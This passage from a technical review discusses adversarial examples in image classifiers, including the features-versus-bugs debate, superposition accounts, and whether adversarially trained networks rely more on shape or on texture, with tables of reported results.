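where $g$ gives the activations of the robust network's last layer before the class scores. The altered image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Features that the robust network ignores should still come from the randomly chosen image, so they shouldn't predict the label. A new network then had ordinary training on these images, with no attack. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

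| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 size 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made ordinarily trained networks considerably more robust, so a network's fragility depends partly on its data. Adversarial training made networks much more robust than this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found the same gap in L-infinity. At 8/255, their adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained on robust-feature images kept 2.0%. Their analysis suggests that the second network still learned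 non-robust features, although its training images were built to contain few of them.

### Training on the wrong labels

The second experiment had five steps:

1. Train a standard network.
2. Give each training image a wrong target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next in the list, so that all cats become "deer". (The random choice occasionally picks the correct class.)
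3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD until the network chooses the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbations had an L2 size of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. A person looking through the new training set would therefore see clear photographs with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

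| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the harder test because everything visible in the training images is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes to call cats "deer" would misclassify nearly every cat in the test set. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the perturbations contained information that also holds for ordinary photographs. This also answers the fragile-twin objection, because if the attack had changed only a useless quantity, the new network would have learned nothing from it that helped classify those photographs.

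The result also holds for small L-infinity perturbations. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the random-label version on five sets of medical images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. The new networks reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

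So a pattern can look like noise and still carry information about the class. A noisy perturbation picture doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing real, and smoothing the picture may delete something the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude that making explanations easier to read without changing the model hides part of what the model relies on. However, the experiment tests tens of thousands of perturbations together, so the new network could have learned from a weak pattern common to all of them, even if most of each perturbation was accidental.

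The useful patterns may be familiar to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Leakage of robust features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features explain part of the random-label result. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, its correlation with the assigned label rises from 0 to about 0.1, because the attack shifts the feature slightly towards each image's assigned label. A network could learn from this weak correlation with an ordinary, visible feature. If all cats and dogs swap labels, the correlation only rises from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still predicts the opposite of the assigned label.

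Goh measured the leakage with ten features taken from a robust linear model. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-label images. With next-class labels it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. More complex robust features could account for more of the total, so 23.5% is a lower bound on the leakage. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had designed the next-class version to exclude leakage. The next-class result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-label result of 63.3%.

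### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find perturbations without useful features. The method attacks one network $f$ while keeping a group of other networks $f_i$, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. For an image with correct class $y$ and target class $t$, it minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right].$$

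Nakkiran used ten other networks and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then repeated the next-class experiment.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the perturbed images: agreement with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: agreement with next-class labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

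Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another one. A network trained on them learned to call cats "deer", as a person would from the same training set. Crawford and colleagues repeated this test in 2026 and got 7.8% accuracy on the correct labels, compared with 33.4% for ordinary PGD.

A network can also be fragile when the data have no fragile features. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through 10,000 such images. But after it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

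Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed that useful non-robust features exist, and that fixing a network's other faults would therefore not make it robust. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples were features. They also noted that networks learned nothing from perturbations that did not transfer between networks, as they would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

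### Which kind the smallest perturbations are

If both kinds of perturbation exist, we need to know which kind a minimum-norm attack is likely to return. Crawford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four extra copies of each network, trained from different random starting weights. They measured how far a perturbation changed the copies' average output and divided this by the typical difference between the copies' outputs on real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation affected the copies about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it exploited a weakness of the attacked network alone, which they call a bug. The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks that scored below 0.1.

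| L-infinity limit | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Small perturbations are often bugs, and large ones mostly use features that the copies share. Crawford and colleagues also adapted FMN to find the smallest perturbation that changes shared features. Its average size was 0.013 (3.3/255) for the standard network and 0.051 (13/255) for the robust one. But an ordinary attack limited to 3/255 had already reduced the standard network's accuracy to 3.7%. So for many images, the minimum perturbation is probably smaller than any that uses shared features, and a picture of it may show little more than a quirk of one network.

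The score is only a proxy, because copies with the same architecture and training data may share mistakes, which the score would count as features. Crawford and colleagues themselves expect a continuum between the two kinds.

Another of their results suggests a check that takes less computation. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 still received the target label. Only 3.9% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and most were again classified as their original class. The check suits networks whose training included the same random changes.

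### Interference between features

Another account places the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 units may have to represent thousands of features, and it can do so by giving each one a direction in its 512-dimensional space instead of a unit of its own. This is called superposition. So many directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, and $h$ is the layer's activation, reading off feature $j$ gives

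$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Interference is the sum of what other features add to a feature's reading because their directions overlap with its own. It stays small in ordinary photographs, which activate few features at once. But suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap the "cat" direction by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the "cat" reading without adding anything cat-like to the picture.

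Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had room for every class, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

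They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the last layer before the class scores. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted how a perturbation would affect classes other than the source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

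*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that increasing superposition in toy networks made them more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in real networks. In a ResNet-18, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as estimated by an auxiliary network that splits activations into separate features. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness changed.

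On this account, perturbations are partly bugs and partly features. They act on real features, which Gorton and Lewis suggest is why a network can learn from mislabelled perturbed images, but they succeed because of how one network packs those features together. The account would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they alter many unrelated features at once. When Stevinson and colleagues' attack changed an image's classification from truck to car, it also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Part of a perturbation picture may therefore be unrelated to both the old class and the new one.

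### Are adversarial examples mostly features?

The wrong-label experiment is the best argument that perturbations reveal real features of the data. Other evidence fits this view but doesn't settle the question. Perturbations transfer between networks, but this may be because networks trained on the same data share faults. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which would happen if it removed useful features, but general limits on what a network can learn might have the same effect. People who favour the feature view discount Nakkiran's perturbations because an attacker has to add a special term to find them. However, Crawford and colleagues found mostly bugs using plain PGD at 1/255, which weakens that objection.

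The superposition explanation is disputed too. One objection is that a network that stores more features gives an attacker more features to change, so crowding could accompany vulnerability without causing it. Another is that narrow layers should be more crowded, yet Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. Critics of the second objection reply that two networks with the same number of units and the same features should have about the same overall crowding, whatever their shape. They add that superposition would make adversarial examples common in all networks, and that these examples would still be bugs.

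*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses a stricter standard for what counts as a feature. If non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just predict the labels of one task.

If standard models rely on non-robust features, those features should sometimes cause errors on unmodified photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A robust ResNet-50 was right and a standard one wrong on 2,140 of them (the reverse was true of 5,002). Filtering out fine detail corrected the standard network on 31.8% of the 2,140. But some of these images may just be borderline cases, where any small edit can change the answer. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group and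 added a similar number of new ones, as we would expect of borderline images.

### Do perturbations affect people?

If perturbations carry information about a class, people might respond to it as well. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each to cut short further processing. The viewer then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers built the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image as the eye does. The L-infinity size was 32/255 or 40/255, at least eight times the usual ImageNet limit.

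Perturbed pictures caused more errors than unmodified ones. They also caused more errors than pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The inverted perturbation is equally strong but no longer lines up with the object. This second difference was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, viewers might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" at size 40/255 and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three groups, they picked the target class significantly more than half the time, a bias that a general loss of picture quality could not produce.

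Significance levels don't measure how large an effect is. In the most striking single case, one of four viewers mistook the original picture of a spider for a snake, while four of six mistook the perturbed version for one. The researchers singled out this image as one that people often got wrong, so it provides little evidence about the average effect.

People given unlimited time generally still recognised the original class. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations broke up or strengthened edges, changed textures and exploited dark areas, but they did not test these effects in a controlled way. Their experiment shows that people can respond to patterns in large perturbations that fool many networks, but not that they respond to the much smaller minimum perturbation of a single network.

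### Predictive, meaningful and defining features

Whether a feature predicts the label, whether people recognise it and whether it defines the class are separate questions.

| Feature of airplane photographs | Predicts the label | Meaningful to people | Defines the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faint pixel pattern common in such photographs | yes | no | no |
| Blue sky | yes | yes | no |
| Wings and fuselage | yes | yes | yes |

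The wrong-label experiment shows only that some patterns belong in the first row, and even their predictive value depends on the data. The balanced accuracy of Mouton and colleagues' standard network fell from 88.55% on clean tissue images to 24.89% on versions corrupted with blur, noise or altered contrast. Their adversarially trained network scored lower on clean images (76.08%) but higher on corrupted ones (45.78%).

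Adversarial training discourages a network from using the faint pattern, because a small perturbation can reverse it, but does not discourage it from using the sky. A blue sky is still blue after every pixel value has changed by 4/255, so a robust model can rely on it just as a standard model can.

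## Shape against texture: which cue robust models use

A robust model can't rely on faint pixel patterns, so it has to recognise an airplane by other features, and many researchers think it uses the airplane's shape. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that alter an object's shape or texture and compare how standard and robust models respond.

### Preference and reliance

Global shape is an object's overall outline, as seen in a silhouette. Local shape is the form of its distinctive parts, such as a beak or a wheel. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book, which have similar rectangular outlines but different details inside. Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or honeycomb, so small patches from different places look alike. The categories overlap, since a leopard's coat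 is a texture but each spot on it has a shape.

A model's preference is the cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. Its reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when we remove that cue. Suppose a model recognises cats equally well by their outline or their fur, but follows the fur whenever the two disagree. It always prefers texture, but it doesn't rely on texture at all, because it still recognises the cat by its outline when we remove the fur pattern from an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that a model may follow one cue over the other only because that cue is more prominent in the picture.

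### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard test of preference in 2019. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The test has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. If a model names the shape's class on $n_s$ images and the texture's class on $n_t$ images, its shape bias is

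$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

For example, if a model assigns 200 images to the shape's class, 600 to the texture's class and 400 to other classes, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, because the 400 other answers are excluded.

When shape and texture conflict, people mostly classify an image by its shape, while standard convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image, mostly classify it by its texture. One such CNN, a standard ResNet-50, has a shape bias of about 22%.

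### The case for shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared standard and robust ResNet-18s on altered photographs. They used Caltech-256, which has 257 classes of objects, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and small pictures. One alteration, stylising, repainted each photograph in the style of a random painting. Another, saturation, pushed each pixel value $v$ towards 0 or 1 with the formula

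$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. At $p = 1024$, the highest level tested, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.998 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.002, so little remains except areas of nearly pure colour and the edges between them. The table gives each model's accuracy on altered versions of images it had classified correctly.

| ResNet-18 | Caltech-256, stylised | Caltech-256, saturated | Tiny ImageNet, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, saturated |
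|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.83% | 20.03% | 7.25% | 1.93% |
| Standard, undertrained | 9.75% | 23.08% | 7.16% | 2.65% |
| L-infinity training, 1/255 | 22.07% | 34.80% | 18.31% | 10.81% |
| L-infinity training, 8/255 | 19.75% | 51.91% | 18.81% | 33.96% |

Zhang and Zhu included the undertrained model because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate model might respond differently to altered images for that reason alone. The undertrained model had about the same clean accuracy as some of the robust models but did much worse on the altered images, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

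Cutting photographs into a grid of patches and shuffling them breaks up the shape but keeps most of the texture. Robust models usually lost more accuracy than standard ones on these shuffled images, though with an 8 by 8 grid all the models did about equally badly. The robust models' sensitivity maps followed the objects' contours, which is weaker evidence that they rely on shape.

However, saturation is an imperfect test of shape because it can amplify faint texture. Neighbouring pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51, for example, become almost black and almost white. A model that ignores fine noise could therefore do well on saturated images without being better at recognising outlines.

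Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, extended the comparison to full ImageNet and the cue-conflict test. They trained robust versions of three architectures on L2 perturbations of size up to 3 rather than L-infinity perturbations. A perturbation of size 3 changes each value by about 2/255 if it is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture.

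The cue-conflict test used 1,200 images, leaving out another 80 whose shape and texture came from the same class. The other tests used only photographs that both the standard and the robust version of an architecture had classified correctly (27,343 for ResNet-50), so both versions started from 100% accuracy. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the standard model and the second for the robust one.

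| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias on cue-conflict images | 26.4% / 65.3% | 25.1% / 65.6% | 22.2% / 70.4% |
| Accuracy on scrambled patches | 34.6% / 16.9% | 49.7% / 31.2% | 58.0% / 34.5% |
| Accuracy on stylised images | 6.3% / 9.1% | 13.7% / 12.5% | 10.7% / 15.6% |
| Accuracy on black-and-white images | 20.1% / 35.3% | 43.5% / 44.6% | 17.0% / 53.9% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7% / 9.3% | 10.2% / 24.1% | 4.0% / 22.3% |

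The results for scrambled patches are averages over 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids. The black-and-white images contain no greys, and the silhouettes show only a filled outline.

The ResNet-50 results are consistent. Compared with the standard version, the robust version followed shape more often when shape and texture conflicted, lost more accuracy when scrambling destroyed shape, and lost less when texture was missing. It doesn't seem to be more fragile in general, because its accuracy was only eight points lower than the standard version's on 15 common distortions, such as noise and blur, compared with nearly 24 points lower on scrambled patches. The results for other architectures are less consistent. The robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images, and the robust AlexNet gained less than two points on silhouettes.

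Even the robust ResNet-50 misclassified more than three quarters of the silhouettes, so an outline alone was usually not enough for it to classify the image correctly. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe robust models as relying heavily on shape.

### Does it hold for L-infinity training?

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) repeated the cue-conflict test on models trained with L-infinity perturbations. ResNet-50's predictions matched the shape's class on 17.4% of all cue-conflict images after standard training, 44.0% after L2 training at size 3 and 43.1% after L-infinity training at 4/255. These figures are lower than the shape bias because they count answers that match neither cue as errors. People named the shape's class on 77.6% of the images.

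The effect also appeared in vision transformers, an architecture that compares patches from across the whole image. The smallest transformer tested predicted the shape's class on 25.6% of images after standard training and 46.8% after L-infinity adversarial training at 4/255.

Other pictures without normal texture gave weaker results. The table compares the standard ResNet-50 with the one trained on L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255.

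| | Standard | L-infinity, 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 60.5% | 91.6% |
| Photographs with reduced contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on edge drawings by only two points and slightly lowered it on sketches. If it had made the network much better at recognising shapes, we would expect clear gains on these pictures too. The silhouette result also depends on the picture set. Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 was nearly six times as accurate on silhouettes as its standard counterpart, but the ratio here is only 1.2. Chen and colleagues generated their silhouettes automatically from photographs, without selecting the clear ones.

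The large drop at low contrast suggests another explanation for the cue-conflict results. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore slight changes, and reducing the contrast makes the differences between an object and its surroundings similarly slight. The same insensitivity would weaken the network's response to fine, faint texture, so shape would be the stronger cue in a conflict even if the network had become no better at recognising shapes.

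### Filters and detectors inside robust networks

Chen and colleagues examined their networks' filters to find the cause of the shift towards shape. The first-layer filters of the robust AlexNet looked smoother than those of the standard one and let less random noise through. The team measured smoothness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights in a filter. Its average across layers fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. But smoother filters can't fully explain the shift, because the average rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0, even though that network's shape bias increased the most.

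They also used Network Dissection to label each network's channels, the separate maps of activity that a layer produces. This method compares where a channel is active with image regions that people have marked as, for example, "dog", "striped" or "red", and gives the channel the label whose regions best overlap its activity. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors.

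It seemed odd that a network that prefers shape would have more texture detectors, so Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many cue-conflict decisions changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a "texture" channel changed almost twice as many texture-based decisions as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of each. A channel's label is therefore a poor guide to what it contributes. For example, one channel in the standard AlexNet was labelled "spiralled" but helped the network recognise clocks and cars by shape.

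The robust channels appear to be general detectors of simple features such as edges and colours, which later layers can combine in many ways. This is consistent both with a network that has lost fine detail and with one that has learned about whole outlines.

### Objections to cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the test. Style transfer copies more than texture, so an image with the "texture" of a chair may also contain chair colours and pieces of chair outline. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each class as a silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

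*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi and colleagues, 2025) supports the objection about area. Removing the texture from the background raised models' shape bias although the object's shape stayed the same, so a higher shape bias can come from a weaker texture signal. For standard models, the increase was about as large as the one that training on stylised images had produced on the ordinary test.

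Kim and colleagues tested whether people could recognise both cues. Participants identified the shape's class 78% of the time but the texture's class only 42% of the time. So when a model fails to name the texture, the reason may be that the picture doesn't show it clearly.

Another objection is that the formula doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape's class on 8% of images and the texture's class on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that names them on 80% and 20%. A third problem is that the test counts only answers from its own 16 classes. If a model's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and the test excludes rabbits, the test records its answer as "cat". When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were allowed, standard models named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%.

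These objections matter less for comparing two models than for describing one. Standard and robust models are tested on the same images, so uneven images can't explain why their answers differ. The formula alone doesn't explain the difference either, because Gavrikov and colleagues found that the share of all images classified by shape more than doubled. But shape and texture still compete in every image, so a model that responds less to texture can give more shape answers without getting better at recognizing shape.

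Other evidence suggests that the cue-conflict score reflects more than the test's flaws. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) measures shape bias without style transfer or conflicting cues. It compares models' accuracy on two versions of each photograph, one with smoothed surfaces and preserved edges and the other with its pieces rearranged. Across 43 models, the resulting shape bias correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score.

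### Removing a cue instead

Burgert and colleagues measured how much models rely on each cue by suppressing one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 classes. They disrupted global shape by shuffling patches in a 3 by 3 grid, and local shape by shuffling patches in a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each model kept. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text.

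| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. If so, adversarial training can't have switched CNNs from relying on texture to relying on shape.

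None of the 12 models in their comparison was adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't show how adversarial training changes a model's reliance on shape or texture. "Modern training recipe" means longer training with more varied images.

The comparison between cues is also uneven. In Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, at nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen more after shuffling partly because shuffling was the stronger intervention. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a cue completely and that shuffling adds artificial edges where patches meet.

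Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the interventions equally strong. They described every picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 classes. If $J$ is the spread between classes divided by the spread within them, the damage done by an alteration is

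$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If the ratio falls from 2 on the original pictures to 1.5 after blurring, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and smoothly warped them to suppress shape, then compared accuracy at equal damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

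This doesn't settle the matter, because blur also weakens the edges that define shape, and different alterations might count as equally damaging under other measurements. The method of scrambling may matter just as much. Heinert and colleagues divided each picture into 32 irregular cells, slightly larger on average than the patches in a 6 by 6 grid, and filled each cell with a random piece of the same picture. A ResNet-101 classified 84.8% of these pictures correctly, compared with 98.9% of the originals. Burgert and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with square patches. The networks and their training differ, and a random piece can show the same part of an object twice, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as a general measure of reliance on shape.

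Most of the evidence on which cues robust models rely on still comes from the scrambling tests of Zhang and Zhu and of Chen and colleagues. These tests compare a standard and a robust model on the same altered pictures, so they don't require shape and texture to be suppressed equally. The robust model loses more accuracy when patches are scrambled, which is reasonable evidence that it relies more on the arrangement of parts, although it could also be reacting more strongly to the artificial edges between patches.

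### A new benchmark finds no shift

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues released REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry, with 300 source pictures per class. To make a shape image, they blurred the inside of the object, extracted its contours and drew them in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

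The benchmark scores a model by where the correct class ranks among all its answers. The model scores 1 on an image if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Its average over all shape images is its shape score, and its average over all texture images is its texture score. Its shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

Kim and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with 12 adversarially trained ones, seven trained with L2 perturbations and five with L-infinity perturbations. The adversarially trained models preferred shape significantly more than the standard model on cue-conflict images (p = 0.0000519), but their preference did not differ significantly from the standard model's on the new images (p = 0.489). The table shows some of these models.

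| ResNet-50 | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | Shape score, new images | Texture score, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| L2 training, size 3 | 68.8% | 0.492 | 0.498 |
| L-infinity training, 4/255 | 64.3% | 0.496 | 0.514 |
| L-infinity training, 8/255 | 73.6% | 0.527 | 0.504 |

After L-infinity training at 4/255, the network's shape bias on cue-conflict images nearly tripled, but its shape preference on the new images stayed at about 49%. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not increase the use of either cue. This is true on average, since the 12 robust models had a mean shape score of 0.534 and a mean texture score of 0.527, both below the standard model's. The texture score fell in all 12 models, but the shape score rose in three, all trained with small perturbations, and one of those rises was within the margin of error.

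Part of the fall may reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than a change in how the networks use shape or texture. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 63.9% after L-infinity training at 4/255. Scores also varied between models with nearly the same training. L2 training gave a shape score of 0.66 at size 0.05 and 0.51 at size 0.1. With one standard network as the baseline, differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret.

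### How much weight the new result can bear

Kim and colleagues validated their benchmark by checking its results against the effects they expected from five kinds of training. They expected four kinds, such as training on images with altered textures, to increase shape preference, and the benchmark showed significant increases for all four. They expected adversarial training to cause no change, reasoning that it teaches resistance to invisible noise and does not directly improve the perception of shape or texture.

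The finding about robust models is therefore partly circular. If we accept the benchmark because it showed no shift after adversarial training, we can't use it as independent evidence that there is no shift. A researcher who expected robust models to prefer shape, as Zhang and Zhu's results suggest, would have counted the same outcome as a failure of the benchmark. The four other expectations still support the benchmark, but they don't show that it would detect the change that adversarial training causes.

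The expectation is also questionable, because adversarial training could change a network's preference by reducing its response to texture, without teaching it anything about shape. The test didn't detect a difference (p = 0.489), but one may still exist.

The choice of classes matters too. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training did change preference significantly (p = 0.006), while the four other kinds of training did not. They take this as a reason to use only distinctive classes. That is sensible for a clear test, but many objects in ordinary photographs are not distinctive in this way. The 12 robust models also differed significantly from the standard one on Burgert and colleagues' test (p = 0.000002), but the p-value doesn't show the direction of the difference.

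More fundamentally, the two benchmarks measure different things. Each REFINED-BIAS image contains only one cue, so the benchmark's scores measure how well a model recognises an object from that cue alone. Kim and colleagues call the ratio of the scores a preference, but no image tests which cue a model follows when both are present. As the cat example at the start of this section shows, a model could recognise both cues equally well and still always follow one of them when they conflict. Robust models could therefore follow shape more often on cue-conflict images without any change in their REFINED-BIAS ratio.

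### Do models that follow shape resist attacks better?

If using shape makes a model robust, shape bias should predict robustness across many kinds of models. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, workshop paper, October 2025) tested 144 ImageNet models on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure its accuracy on altered pictures. The researchers then attacked the models with AutoAttack at L-infinity sizes of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, well below the usual 4/255, because most models would have failed completely at larger sizes.

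Average scores predicted robustness poorly. At the smallest perturbation size, similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, similarity to human behaviour explained 6%, and accuracy on altered pictures explained 19%. At 1/255, none of the three had a statistically significant relationship with robustness.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Among the tests of accuracy on altered pictures, two sets of cue-conflict tests that reward shape-based answers kept the strongest positive correlation at 1/255. Among the brain benchmarks, similarity to responses to natural textures in V2, an early visual area, was the best predictor at that size. Robust models may therefore process texture differently as well as giving it less weight. At smaller sizes, tests with distorted silhouettes also predicted robustness. Hoak and colleagues take this as a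 sign that being able to recognise objects without their normal global shape makes a model less robust.

Hoak and colleagues conclude that models which classify by shape will be more robust, but a correlation can't establish this. Their collection includes adversarially trained models, and adversarial training increases both robustness and shape bias. Those models alone could produce a correlation, even if using shape more didn't make a model more robust.

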